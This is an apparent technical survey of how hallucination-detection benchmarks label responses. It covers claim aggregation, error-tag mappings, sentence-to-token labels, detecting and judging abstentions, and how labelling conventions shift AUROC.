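If 3% of claims are false and errors are independent, about 14% of answers with 5 claims will contain at least one false claim, compared with 60% of answers with 30 claims, even though the model is equally accurate per claim. In practice errors tend to cluster, since a model that invents a person will also invent that person's career, so the share of answers with an error probably rises more slowly with length.

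A detector's score can depend on length in the same way. If a response's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, a longer response has more chances to score high. Longer responses are then more likely both to be labelled as hallucinated and to score high, which increases AUROC even if the detector cannot locate a single error.

The rule also gives the same label to a response with one small error and a response that is wrong throughout, although the two are not equally easy to detect. On RAGTruth, Liu and colleagues tested a Perplexity model that returns only a verdict and a probability. It caught 57% of the responses with one annotated span, 96% of those with three or more, and 42% of those whose annotated errors were all subtle. GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, caught 91% of the single-span responses, but it also wrongly flagged 28.8% of the clean ones, compared with 3.2% for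 the Perplexity model. A detector's recall on a dataset therefore depends partly on how many errors a typical bad response contains.

One alternative is to label a response 1 if more than a certain proportion of its claims are false. With a cutoff of 10%, a 5-claim answer needs only one false claim to get the label, but a 30-claim answer needs four. If 3% of claims are false, 14% of the short answers and only about 1% of the long ones are labelled 1, which reverses the length effect. A serious error can also go unlabelled if the answer contains enough safe, trivial statements. *FActScore* similarly warns that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts.

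A severity cutoff counts only serious errors. It comes closest to what users care about, but it requires a severity rating for each error, which few datasets include. RAGTruth's "evident" and "subtle" tags are an imperfect substitute because they describe how obvious an error is, not how much harm it could do. Ignoring the subtle errors would also remove the cases on which the Perplexity model performed worst.

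| Rule | 5 claims, one trivial error | 30 claims, one dangerous error | Effect of length on the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any false claim | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| More than 10% of claims false | 1 | 0 | Falls in this example |
| Any serious error | 0 | 1 | Rises, but more slowly |
| Each claim labelled separately | one 1, four 0s | one 1, 29 0s | None |

Evaluating each claim separately is the best choice if the detector can score claims or spans, because claim labels don't have to be combined into one label per response. However, an answer with 30 claims then counts six times as much as one with 5. Claims from the same answer also tend to be right or wrong together, so a thousand claims from fifty answers provide less evidence than a thousand independent claims would. For detectors that give one score per response, the any-error rule is acceptable if researchers also report results within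 groups of responses of similar length.

### Six error tags and two sets of labels

Annotators sometimes record the type of each error, and whoever converts the benchmark then has to specify which types count. FAVABench contains 460 responses from ChatGPT and Llama in which people marked errors with six tags. Liu and colleagues turned it into two datasets. The tags "entity", "relation" and "contradictory" count as factual contradiction, while "invented", "unverifiable" and "subjective" count as factual fabrication.

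| Tags in the response | Responses | Contradiction set | Fabrication set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction tags only | 109 | 1 | excluded |
| Fabrication tags only | 83 | excluded | 1 |
| Both kinds | 115 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 153 | 0 | 0 |

Because of the exclusions, a 0 in the FAVABench part of the data means that annotators found none of the six error types. Otherwise, a response with an invented award but no contradicted fact would be labelled 0 in the contradiction set.

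The drawback is that each set leaves out responses that a detector would have to classify in use, which changes the base rate. In the contradiction set, 59% of responses are labelled hallucinated. The figure would be 49% if the 83 excluded responses counted as not hallucinated, and 67% if any of the six tags made a response hallucinated. The two sets also share 268 responses, so a researcher who pools the sets will count these twice and may put one copy in training and the other in testing.

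This mapping labels a response containing an unverifiable claim as 1 in the fabrication set, but drops it from the contradiction set if it has no other kind of error. The "subjective" tag is more doubtful. Liu and colleagues treat it as overclaiming, but an opinion that cannot be true or false would not count as a hallucination if the standard is factual correctness. Anyone who wants a general dataset from FAVABench should go back to the six tags and decide how to label each one.

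FAVABench's annotators also wrote corrections into the text. Liu and colleagues removed these and restored the words the annotators had deleted. Without this step, a judge would have read corrected sentences still labelled 1.

### From a bad sentence to its tokens

Some datasets have labels only for sentences, but the detector needs them for tokens. HalluRAG, for example, is a set of answers based on Wikipedia passages in which GPT-4o labelled each sentence. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) converted these labels by marking every token of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. In the Jack Higgins example, this would give all eight words of the second sentence the label 1, although seven of them are not hallucinated.

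The detector passes an answer through an open-weight model with and without the retrieved documents and compares the activations for each token. It was tested on HalluRAG and on RAGTruth, where people had marked the exact hallucinated spans. The ranges cover the three models that supplied the activations. Average precision is a detector's precision averaged over thresholds. A detector that guesses at random scores close to the share of tokens labelled 1.

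| Dataset | Source of the token labels | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | spans marked by people | 0.92–0.94 | 0.55–0.59 |
| HalluRAG | whole sentences labelled by GPT-4o | 0.82–0.84 | 0.73–0.77 |

Average precision is higher on HalluRAG than on RAGTruth, but AUROC is lower. A simple baseline that performed slightly below chance had an average precision of about 0.05 on RAGTruth and 0.27 on HalluRAG. This suggests that tokens labelled 1 are around five times as common in HalluRAG, which alone would raise average precision. If HalluRAG's labels mark many harmless words as errors, we would expect its AUROC to be lower, although the datasets also differ in their questions, documents and annotators.

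The HalluRAG test labels are just as coarse as the training labels, so the result cannot show whether Furumai and colleagues' detector finds the wrong words within a bad sentence. Only the RAGTruth result supports that, although they interpret the HalluRAG result as a sign that their detector copes with coarse and noisy labels.

Success with tokens did not fully carry over to whole answers either. Furumai and colleagues gave each answer the score of its highest-scoring token. With Llama's activations on RAGTruth, their detector beat its rival RAGLens on tokens by 0.928 to 0.895, but on whole answers RAGLens, which had trained on answer-level labels, was slightly ahead at 0.901 to 0.896.

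It is safer to train a detector at the level where the labels are reliable. CH-Wang and colleagues did this by training separate probes for spans and for whole responses. Another solution is to use the span part of Obeso's loss, which could treat a bad sentence as one long span in which at least one token has to score high. The probe could then give the other seven words of the Higgins sentence low scores.

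## Recognising abstentions and judging whether they were warranted

The text of a response usually shows whether the model abstained. Judging whether the abstention was warranted takes more information, because that depends on whether the question has an answer and on what the model could have said instead.

### Borderline responses

In the narrow sense, a model abstains when it gives no answer and says it does not know or cannot tell. Two published rules are broader. OpenAI's "not attempted" grade for SimpleQA does not depend on whether the model expresses uncertainty, so it also covers a response that tells the user to look the answer up online. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 35,000 questions to test whether models abstain when they should. It counts as abstention any response that avoids answering directly, including one that adds caveats or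 answers only part of the question.

The table applies both rules, as worded, to eight kinds of response. Unless an example gives a different question, the model was asked which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Kind of response | Example | SimpleQA grade | Abstention in AbstentionBench? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "I don't know" | "I don't know who scored." | not attempted | yes |
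| Hedged wrong answer | "Possibly Virgil van Dijk, but I'm not sure." | incorrect | yes, if the doubt is explicit enough |
| Hedged right answer | "Possibly Wout Weghorst, but I'm not sure." | correct | yes, if the doubt is explicit enough |
| Partial answer | "A forward who came on as a substitute." | not attempted | possibly |
| Correction of a false premise | "Leopards don't have wings," when asked how fast winged leopards fly | no reference answer to compare | yes |
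| Request for clarification | "How much does your dog weigh?" when asked for a dose at 5 mg/kg | no reference answer to compare | yes |
| Safety refusal | "I can't help with that request." | not attempted | probably |
| Empty or cut-off output | Text that stops before naming anyone | not attempted | no rule |

The rules differ most on hedged answers. SimpleQA grades the answer and ignores the hedge, so a model can't avoid being marked wrong by adding "I think". AbstentionBench's broader rule makes sense for questions that have no right answer, where the main concern is whether the model warned the user. But in a hallucination dataset, it would count many tentative errors as abstentions. Hedged responses are better graded as answers, with the hedge recorded separately so that researchers can still tell a tentative error from a confident one.

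Partial answers and corrections also contain claims that a grader has to check. If a model rejects a true premise by replying that the Netherlands and Argentina never met at that World Cup, its correction is a hallucination. A request for clarification is an abstention only if the model doesn't also give an answer.

Safety refusals need their own category because they reflect a judgement about harm, not a lack of knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a set of safety questions for this reason. But they told the LLM judge to count a bare apology and refusal to assist as an abstention, so it would probably confuse safety refusals with other abstentions in a dataset that contained both.

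Empty and unfinished outputs are usually technical failures, and researchers have handled them in at least three ways:

- Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, a benchmark of nine tasks, count an empty response as an abstention on the tasks where the model should decline. A model that fails to produce any text therefore gets credit for caution.
- Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, a test built on more than 60,000 invented terms and names, leave out reasoning models' outputs that never reach a final answer.
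- Kirichenko and colleagues interrupt the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and make the model give a final answer.

Whether unfinished outputs count as abstentions can matter a lot for reasoning models. In Jung and Gonen's test, GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort made up a meaning for 41% of invented terms, counting only finished outputs. If a quarter of all outputs had been unfinished and had counted as abstentions, the rate would have been about 31%. Coding unfinished outputs separately avoids this problem.

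### Phrase lists

The easiest way to find abstentions is to search for typical phrases. Ravichander and colleagues use a list of 26, including "I'm sorry", "I am not familiar with", "Unfortunately," and "I don't". Several others mention search results, so they are useful only if the model has access to search results. The shorter phrases match many ordinary answers, so "Unfortunately, the festival closed in 2020" would count as an abstention. "Nobody recorded her date of birth" would not count, because it contains none of the phrases.

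Ravichander and colleagues add further checks for some tasks. In one task, models are asked about famous meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Here a response also counts as an abstention if Llama-2-70B classifies it as not confirming the meeting. These classifications matched manual labels 83% of the time in a sample of 100. The abstention category therefore mixes admissions of ignorance with responses that correct the false premise by denying the meeting.

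Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, used a list of seven phrases to count refusals in their models' responses. On TriviaQA, fewer than 1% of the greedy answers from each of five models contained any of these phrases. The researchers read the matches and found some false positives. For example, an answer to a question about the Puff Daddy song "Can't Hold Me Down" matched because it repeated the title and "can't" was on the list.

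The list worked worst on StrategyQA, where models reason step by step before answering yes or no. It matched 22.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers, partly because words such as "cannot" are common in reasoning. One response concluded that a character in Dante's *Inferno* "cannot" be reached by a certain route, which is an answer rather than a refusal.

Sampling settings also affect the count. On Natural Questions, the share of Vicuna-7B's responses with a match rose from 1.4% with greedy decoding to 10.0% with sampling at a temperature of 1. If most of these matches are real abstentions, a method that compares greedy and sampled responses will often compare an answer with an abstention.

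Reading the responses that match a phrase list reveals false positives but not the abstentions that the list missed. To estimate how many it missed, researchers also need to read a sample of the responses with no match. A phrase list seems acceptable as a first filter for short answers, but it is a poor final grader, especially for long answers and reasoning.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can recognise abstentions in any wording, but it needs a precise definition and must itself be validated. Kirichenko and colleagues collected 300 responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, chosen to include both cases that an early version of the judge seemed to get right and cases it seemed to get wrong. Annotators marked each response as a full abstention, a partial abstention or no abstention, and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers used half of the responses to improve the judge and the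 other half to test it.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

They chose the smallest model as the judge because it was cheap and about as accurate as the others, but it made different errors. The two larger judges missed about a quarter of the abstentions but rarely mistook an answer for one, while the smallest missed fewer abstentions and mistook answers for them more often.

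False alarms matter more when abstentions are rare. The table's figures imply that about 40% of the test responses were abstentions and that the small judge wrongly flagged about 9% of the rest. At the same error rates, in a set of 1,000 responses with only 50 abstentions, it would find about 42 of them but also flag about 86 answers, so two-thirds of the responses it marked as abstentions would be answers. On the same set, GPT-4o would find 38 or 39 abstentions and wrongly flag about 20 answers. The test sample was selected to include difficult cases, so the error rates may be lower on ordinary data, but precision would still fall as abstentions became rarer.

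The judge's prompt also included a label it did not need, for whether the model should abstain on that question, with a warning that the label could be wrong. A judge told that a question is unanswerable may be more likely to read a vague response as an abstention. This could raise the measured accuracy on questions with correct labels, and including the label mixes up whether a model abstained with whether it should have. A prompt for recognising abstentions should leave this label out.

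For reasoning models, the judge should grade only the final answer, since that is what users usually act on. When Kirichenko and colleagues also gave the judge the reasoning, it found more abstentions but was wrong more often. The reasoning frequently expressed doubt, but the model then gave a definite answer.

Jung and Gonen validated their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against four people who labelled 120 responses. For each person, they tested whether the judge agreed with the other annotators at least as well as that person did, and it passed every time. The judge could therefore reasonably replace one of these annotators, but the test doesn't measure how often the annotators' shared verdict was right. The task was also easier than most, because every question was about something that doesn't exist.

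### False claims inside abstentions

A response can decline to answer and still contain a hallucination. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions, sampled from several models and types of question. In 35.9% of them, the model made specific claims about related subjects. The researchers checked these claims against the web and found false or invented information in 11 responses (17.2% of all 64).

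Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 28%. The questions may also have raised the share, since a question about an invented name is more likely than an ordinary factual question to make a model suggest a real name and describe it.

In a separate analysis, Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, which suggest where such errors occur. Some responses express uncertainty, and others ask for more context. A third type assumes that the user made a spelling mistake and describes something with a similar name. A fourth breaks an unfamiliar term into parts and guesses its meaning. In the last type, the model declines to give the requested detail but treats the subject as real. Suppose someone asks when Methods in Intelligent Human, one of their invented conferences, first took place:

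| Response | Abstained | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| "I know of no conference with that name." | yes | no |
| "I don't know it. Did you mean *Nature*, founded in 1902?" | yes | yes (*Nature* dates from 1869) |
| "The conference has no recorded starting date." | yes | yes (it implies that the conference exists) |
| "It first took place in 1998." | no | yes |

A dataset therefore needs separate fields for "abstained" and "hallucinated". A three-way verdict such as "correct, hallucination or abstention" can't represent the second and third responses, and whoever creates the binary label later can't recover the missing information.

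Common metrics also hide these errors. Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of responses that do not abstain, so the 11 faulty abstentions count as successes. Ravichander and colleagues calculate the share of false facts only for responses that their abstention check classifies as answers, so if a long biography contains "Unfortunately," anywhere, none of its errors are counted.

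### Questions that have no answer

The simplest way to show that an abstention was warranted is to show that the question has no answer. This label depends only on the question, so researchers can reuse it for any model without generating more responses. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish six situations that call for abstention: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since training, the question is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear.

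They built some of these questions by removing information from solvable ones. For the maths problems in GSM8K, they kept only the final question. Bang and colleagues' invented products and species, described earlier, and Jung and Gonen's invented terms serve the same purpose for factual questions.

Each method can mark an answerable question as unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected a version of Natural Questions because many questions were easy to answer even though the supplied passage didn't contain the answer. To find questions about events after training, they compared the October and December 2024 versions of a question set and marked a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed. That label was right for the models they tested, but a newer model may know the December answer.

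Invented terms can also turn out to have a sensible meaning. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real terms and kept only the combinations with no exact match in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. One result is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, and a doctor might reasonably take the phrase to mean skin inflammation caused by it, but an answer explaining it that way would count as a hallucination. The risk is smaller for names of specific events or organisations, although a name missing from the collection may still belong to a real one.

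Averaged over the datasets in *AbstentionBench*, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, abstained on 71% of the questions that called for it. GPT-4o abstained on 69% and o1 on 66%. Results ranged from almost perfect on questions with unknowable answers to almost zero on medical questions without the patient's details. Two models trained further for reasoning abstained much less than the models they were based on, with the rate falling from 66% to 46% for one pair and from 71% to 43% for the other. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Jung and Gonen's 2026 results also suggest that reasoning models abstain less, but they too tested mostly small or older models.

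A label on the question alone cannot show whether a model was right to abstain when the question has an answer. OpenAI reports that o1-preview and o1-mini left more SimpleQA questions unattempted than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and suggests that the extra reasoning may have helped them recognise what they did not know. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so a test based only on the question would count all these abstentions as unwarranted. To judge them fairly, researchers need to know which questions each model could have answered.

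### Ten forced answers

If a question has a reference answer, a researcher can judge whether an abstention was warranted by removing the option to abstain, making the model answer several times and counting the correct answers. Simhi and colleagues' six-answer test of knowledge works in much the same way, but it leaves out questions with mixed results. An abstention dataset can't always leave those questions out, so it needs a cutoff for the number of correct answers.

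Suppose a model abstains on three questions. When made to answer each ten times, it gets the first right nine times, the second four times and the third never.

| The model could have answered if it is right | 9 of 10 correct | 4 of 10 correct | 0 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least once | unwarranted | unwarranted | warranted |
| at least 5 times | unwarranted | warranted | warranted |
| all 10 times | warranted | warranted | warranted |

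Abstaining on the second question is unwarranted under the first cutoff but warranted under the others. Under the strictest cutoff, abstaining is warranted even on a question that the model nearly always gets right. No cutoff is neutral, because choosing one means deciding how reliable an answer must be to be better than none. Five out of ten could be reasonable for a quiz app, but the cutoff should be far higher for a system that recommends drug doses.

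Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. A model with a 40% chance of answering correctly will still get five or more right in 37% of such tests, and so pass the middle cutoff when it should fail. Requiring only one correct answer is especially lenient, since a model with a 10% chance of being right passes about 65% of the time. On true-or-false questions, a model that guesses at random gets at least five right 62% of the time but at least nine right only 1% of the time, so questions with few possible answers need a higher cutoff. Even a higher cutoff won't detect a model that always guesses "true", since it will get all ten right whenever the answer is true.

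A version of the test that uses less compute makes the model answer only once and calls the abstention unwarranted if the answer is correct. Because this counts every lucky guess as knowledge, it is too unreliable for labelling a single response. It can still be useful for estimating the rate of unwarranted abstentions over many questions if the researcher allows for guessing.

Some responses may contain no answer even when the prompt forbids abstaining. If the model abstains five times, answers correctly four times and is wrong once, its score is 4 out of 10 or 4 out of 5, depending on whether the abstentions count. Researchers should say which denominator they used. Storing the counts as well as the verdict also lets others apply a different cutoff.

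When a question has no reference answer, agreement between a model's sampled answers can be used as a proxy for correctness. OpenAI asked models the same SimpleQA questions 100 times and found that more frequent answers were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. But agreement can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

Using a model's sampled answers to judge whether its abstentions were warranted can also favour certain detectors. If a dataset labels an abstention as warranted when the sampled answers vary, a detector that measures the same variation will predict those labels well by construction. Labelling by how many of the answers are correct reduces this overlap but does not remove it, because the model tends to get questions wrong when its answers vary.

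### Abstentions caused by the prompt

The prompt can affect whether a model abstains even when its knowledge stays the same. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested three models on 1,000 logic problems, first asking whether a conclusion was true or false, then adding "Unknown" as a third option, although every conclusion was either true or false. With the third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. The largest effect was on GPT-5.4-nano, which chose it for 69.4% of the problems in the harder of the two datasets.

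When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose those words almost as often, and one wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. However, when the researchers added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four sets of multiple-choice questions, the models chose it at most 7.4% of the time, and accuracy never fell by more than 4.2 points.

To test whether the models could have answered the problems on which they chose "Unknown", Ling and colleagues removed that option. The models then got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that these abstentions reflect a bias and not an inability, but the result only partly supports this. If the models either solved a problem or guessed at random, 66% accuracy means that they solved about 32% of these problems and guessed the rest, so roughly a third of the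 abstentions were unwarranted.

Other results suggest that the abstentions carried some information. Without the extra option, the models were right on 79% of the problems. With it, they were right on about 91% of the problems they answered, so the ones they abstained on were harder than average. They also chose "Unknown" more often on problems that required more steps. When the researchers repeated the test three times, 66.1% of the abstentions recurred every time. This rules out random noise, but genuine uncertainty about particular problems would produce the same pattern.

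The result is also hard to apply to factual questions because the two logic datasets contain problems where "Unknown" is the right answer, since the premises do not settle whether the conclusion is true. A model that chooses "Unknown" on a solvable problem may therefore be making a mistake in logic rather than admitting ignorance. This would also help explain why the extra option had so little effect on the multiple-choice questions, which have no third truth value. The experiment is strong evidence that an extra option changes answers to true-or-false logic problems, but its effect on open-ended answers to factual questions remains to be measured.

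Prompts can also increase warranted abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues instructed models to say "I don't know" when there was too little evidence and to question false assumptions. The models then abstained more often when they should, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions.

The wording of a question can instead lead a model to answer when it should abstain. Jung and Gonen found that six models wrongly treated invented concepts as real in 16.2% of cases when asked directly whether the concepts existed, but in 33.4% when asked what the concepts meant. For GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, the figures for invented terms were 4% and 55%. So in many cases, a model that can recognise an invented term fails to abstain because the question takes the term's existence for granted.

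Abstention labels are specific to a prompt as well as a model. Researchers should store the exact instructions with each response and run the forced-answer test on the same prompt with only the option to abstain removed. If they also change the examples or the format, they can't tell which change made the model answer.

### When "I don't know" is inaccurate

Suppose a model says it does not know who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, but names Jack Higgins ten times out of ten when made to answer. Its abstention contains no false claim about the novel or its author, so a grader who checks the response against the reference will find nothing wrong. The statement that it does not know is still misleading, because the model can reliably produce the answer. A grader can detect this only by asking the model again.

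Whether the statement is strictly false depends on what it means for a model to know something. One could argue that a model knows an answer only if it can give it under the prompt it received, in which case the first response was accurate and the second prompt made the answer available. For labelling, it is enough to record that the model could produce the answer under a stated prompt. This leaves open whether the original response was dishonest or a failure of recall.

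A model's own explanation for abstaining is poor evidence of whether the abstention was warranted. Ling and colleagues asked models that had chosen "Unknown" whether they did so because they could not solve the problem or because it had no definite answer. Depending on the model, 94.6% to 100% of the replies gave the second reason, although all of these problems had a definite answer.

The reasoning that precedes an abstention gives somewhat better evidence, but it is hard to interpret. When the models abstained, an entailment model judged that 40.6% of the reasoning texts reached the right conclusion and 37.4% a wrong one. Ling and colleagues take the 40.6% as a sign that the models had the answer and suppressed it. But with two possible answers, guessing would also produce nearly equal shares of right and wrong conclusions. The entailment model was also unreliable, since it failed to recover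 the right label from about a third of the reasoning texts even when "Unknown" was not an option.

The wording of an abstention also determines what a grader can check. "I don't know" is a claim about the model, and testing it requires more samples, while "nobody knows" and "this cannot be determined" are claims about the world. A model that says nobody knows who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed* has abstained and also made a false claim, so both fields should be marked "yes".

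## Labelling abstentions in data for a detector

If hallucination is defined by factual correctness, an abstention that contains a false claim is a hallucination and should get the label 1. Researchers disagree about how to treat abstentions that make no false claim.

### Abstentions labelled as hallucinated

Suresh and colleagues wanted their detector to find a factually correct response when one exists, so they labelled every other response 1, including refusals. This makes sense for a system that can try again when the detector flags a response. It assumes that an abstention is as unwelcome as a wrong answer, or at least that abstentions are too rare to affect the results. Their phrase counts suggest that abstentions were rare in greedy answers to factual questions but less rare in sampled ones.

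The main objection is that "I don't know" contains no invented fact, so a detector trained on these labels learns to flag honest admissions of ignorance. This does little harm in Suresh and colleagues' system. When their detector flags a response, the system generates an alternative, then abstains if the detector flags that too. A flagged "I don't know" therefore leads to either an alternative that the detector accepts or another abstention. The objection is stronger if someone uses the same labels to train a detector that warns readers.

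Other datasets follow this convention as a side effect of their grading rule. Goldshtein and colleagues used a substring match, and they acknowledge that their labels may penalise appropriate abstention. On HotpotQA, their rule labelled 70% to 75% of the test responses as hallucinated, and the labels don't show how many of these were abstentions. Yang and colleagues used a similarity threshold, which also allows only two verdicts. An abstention would usually count as hallucinated under this rule, since "I don't know" resembles few reference answers.

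### Abstentions labelled as not hallucinated

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *CHORD*, where they train detectors on the activations of some models and test them on others. A response gets the label 1 if the model commits to an answer that doesn't match the reference, and 0 if the answer matches or the model explicitly abstains (the paper's own coding is reversed). This fits their formal goal of recognising responses that do not contradict the true answer, because a plain abstention contradicts nothing.

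This is also the consistent choice under factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues use the same rule in their factual prompt for non-committal answers and vague wrong ones.

The convention assumes that abstentions contain no false claims, which a grader has to check. A stronger objection is that it penalises detectors that measure uncertainty. Such a detector should give abstentions high scores, but each high score then counts as a mistake. This penalty is fair when the detector is used to warn readers, because it should then find false statements rather than gaps in the model's knowledge, but less fair when it is used to decide when the model needs help.

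The convention can also complicate comparisons between models. If one model abstains often and another almost never does, the label 0 covers mostly abstentions for the first and almost only correct answers for the second. If Deng and colleagues moved a detector from one to the other, the task would change along with the model.

### Abstentions dropped from the data

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues exclude abstentions from the test, along with responses for which the judge returned no valid verdict. AUROC then measures only whether hallucinated answers score higher than correct ones. Excluding abstentions avoids having to decide whether they are successes or failures, but it assumes that the detector will never have to score one, perhaps because another part of the system catches them first. The main objection is that dropping abstentions changes which questions the test contains.

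Unanswerable questions need an extra rule. OpenHalDet includes SQuAD v2, in which some passages do not answer the question, so "the passage doesn't say" can be the right response. That response stays in the test with the label 0 if the judge marks it correct, but is dropped if the judge marks it as an abstention. A dataset's documentation should state which verdict takes priority.

OpenHalDet and CHORD treat abstentions differently, even though the papers share four authors and OpenHalDet covers all seven of CHORD's source benchmarks. One drops abstentions and the other labels them 0, so AUROCs from the two papers are not directly comparable, even for the same detector and question set.

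### A third class, and labels based on warrant

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) labels answers as correct, wrong or refusal. Here "refusal" means an abstention for lack of knowledge, not a safety refusal. Refusals get their own class because a two-way grader puts them together with wrong answers, and the model's confidence in its words cannot separate the two afterwards. The study's five most confident refusals averaged about 95% probability per token, much the same as its five most confident wrong answers.

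Keeping abstentions as a third class is the safest way to store the data, because anyone can later merge them with either of the other classes or drop them. This assumes that the grader can recognise abstentions reliably. It also postpones the decision about how to label them, because most detectors and the usual AUROC need two classes. The third class may be too small to analyse. In Kazei's data, Qwen3-1.7B refused only 28 of 2,242 TriviaQA questions.

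A researcher could instead label each abstention 0 if it was warranted and 1 if it was not, because a model should get credit for declining a question it cannot answer but not for declining one it could. AbstentionBench comes close by recording whether each question calls for abstention, although it was built to evaluate models, not detectors. This approach depends on a reliable test of whether an abstention was warranted. For answerable questions, the test usually involves forcing the model to answer several times and choosing a cutoff.

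The main objection to labelling an unwarranted abstention as a hallucination is that it makes no false claim about the subject. If it gets the same label as an invented fact, the detector has to learn two unrelated things. Researchers can avoid this by using a separate field to record whether an abstention is warranted and training a separate detector to predict it.

### How the convention changes AUROC

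AUROC compares every response labelled 1 with every response labelled 0, so one can split it by the kinds of response in each pair. Take the earlier example of a model that gives 500 correct answers, 300 wrong ones and 200 abstentions, and suppose a detector scores them as follows:

- A wrong answer scores higher than a correct one 75% of the time.
- An abstention scores higher than a correct answer 98% of the time.
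- A wrong answer scores higher than an abstention 10% of the time.

**Labelled hallucinated.** Wrong answers and abstentions are both compared with correct answers. There are 300 × 500 = 150,000 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, and 200 × 500 = 100,000 pairs of an abstention and a correct answer. AUROC is the average over all the pairs:

(150,000 × 0.75 + 100,000 × 0.98) / 250,000 = 0.84.

**Dropped.** Only the 150,000 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer remain, so AUROC is 0.75.

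**Labelled not hallucinated.** Wrong answers are compared with correct answers and with abstentions. The second comparison adds 300 × 200 = 60,000 pairs:

(150,000 × 0.75 + 60,000 × 0.10) / 210,000 = 0.56.

The detector and its scores are the same in all three cases. In general, for *w* wrong answers, *c* correct ones and *a* abstentions,

AUROC with abstentions as 1 = (*w* · P(wrong > correct) + *a* · P(abstention > correct)) / (*w* + *a*)

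AUROC with abstentions as 0 = (*c* · P(wrong > correct) + *a* · P(wrong > abstention)) / (*c* + *a*)

where each P is the probability that the first kind of response scores higher.

The convention can also change which of two detectors appears better. Detector A in the table is the one described above. Detector B, which is invented, separates wrong answers from correct ones as well as A does but gives abstentions low scores. A detector based on token probabilities might do this, because abstentions are often fluent stock phrases.

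| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores above correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Abstention scores above correct | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Wrong scores above abstention | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| AUROC, abstentions labelled hallucinated | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| AUROC, abstentions dropped | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, abstentions labelled not hallucinated | 0.56 | 0.81 |

Detector A does much better than the other detector under one convention and much worse under another, and the two tie if the researcher drops abstentions. The choice of convention matters less when abstentions are rare. With 20 abstentions instead of 200, detector A's AUROC would be between 0.72 and 0.77 under every convention.

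Researchers should therefore report the three pairwise values and the number of responses of each kind, so that readers can calculate AUROC under whichever convention suits them. This works for a detector that is already trained or needs no training. However, if a detector was trained on labels that follow one convention, its scores reflect that choice, and testing another convention properly requires retraining it.

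### Kazei's tests with and without refusals

Kazei tested how much of a probe's apparent success came from refusals, using ConfabQA, a new set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts and 153 concern obscure ones, all from before the models' knowledge cutoff, while 488 are classed as concerning later events. Without the obscure questions, every older question would be easy, and a probe could predict wrong answers just by detecting a recent date. One obscure question asks who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.

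The three main models were Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei also gave them samples of TriviaQA and of PopQA, whose questions come from facts in Wikidata. The probes used each model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had generated a word.

Each probe had to beat four baselines that used only information about the question. The first used the question's words, and the second used surface features such as its length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject area to these surface features, and the fourth added both the subject area and the expected difficulty. The probe's margin is its accuracy minus that of the best baseline, in percentage points. For the PopQA and TriviaQA tests, Kazei averaged the margin over 30 random samples with equal numbers of each class, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

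Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions. The original labels grouped refusals with wrong answers, and by the judge's count, 72% of the responses in that group were refusals, so the probe could have done well mostly by predicting when Llama would refuse. To test this, Kazei trained one new probe to separate correct answers from wrong ones, with refusals removed, and another to separate refusals from all other responses.

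| Model and question set | Questions refused | Margin, refusals grouped with wrong answers | Margin, refusals dropped | Margin for predicting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 62.9% | 24.9 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 31.5% | 21.3 | 17.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, PopQA | 1.7% | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 1.2% | 9.6 | 9.4 | 16.0 |

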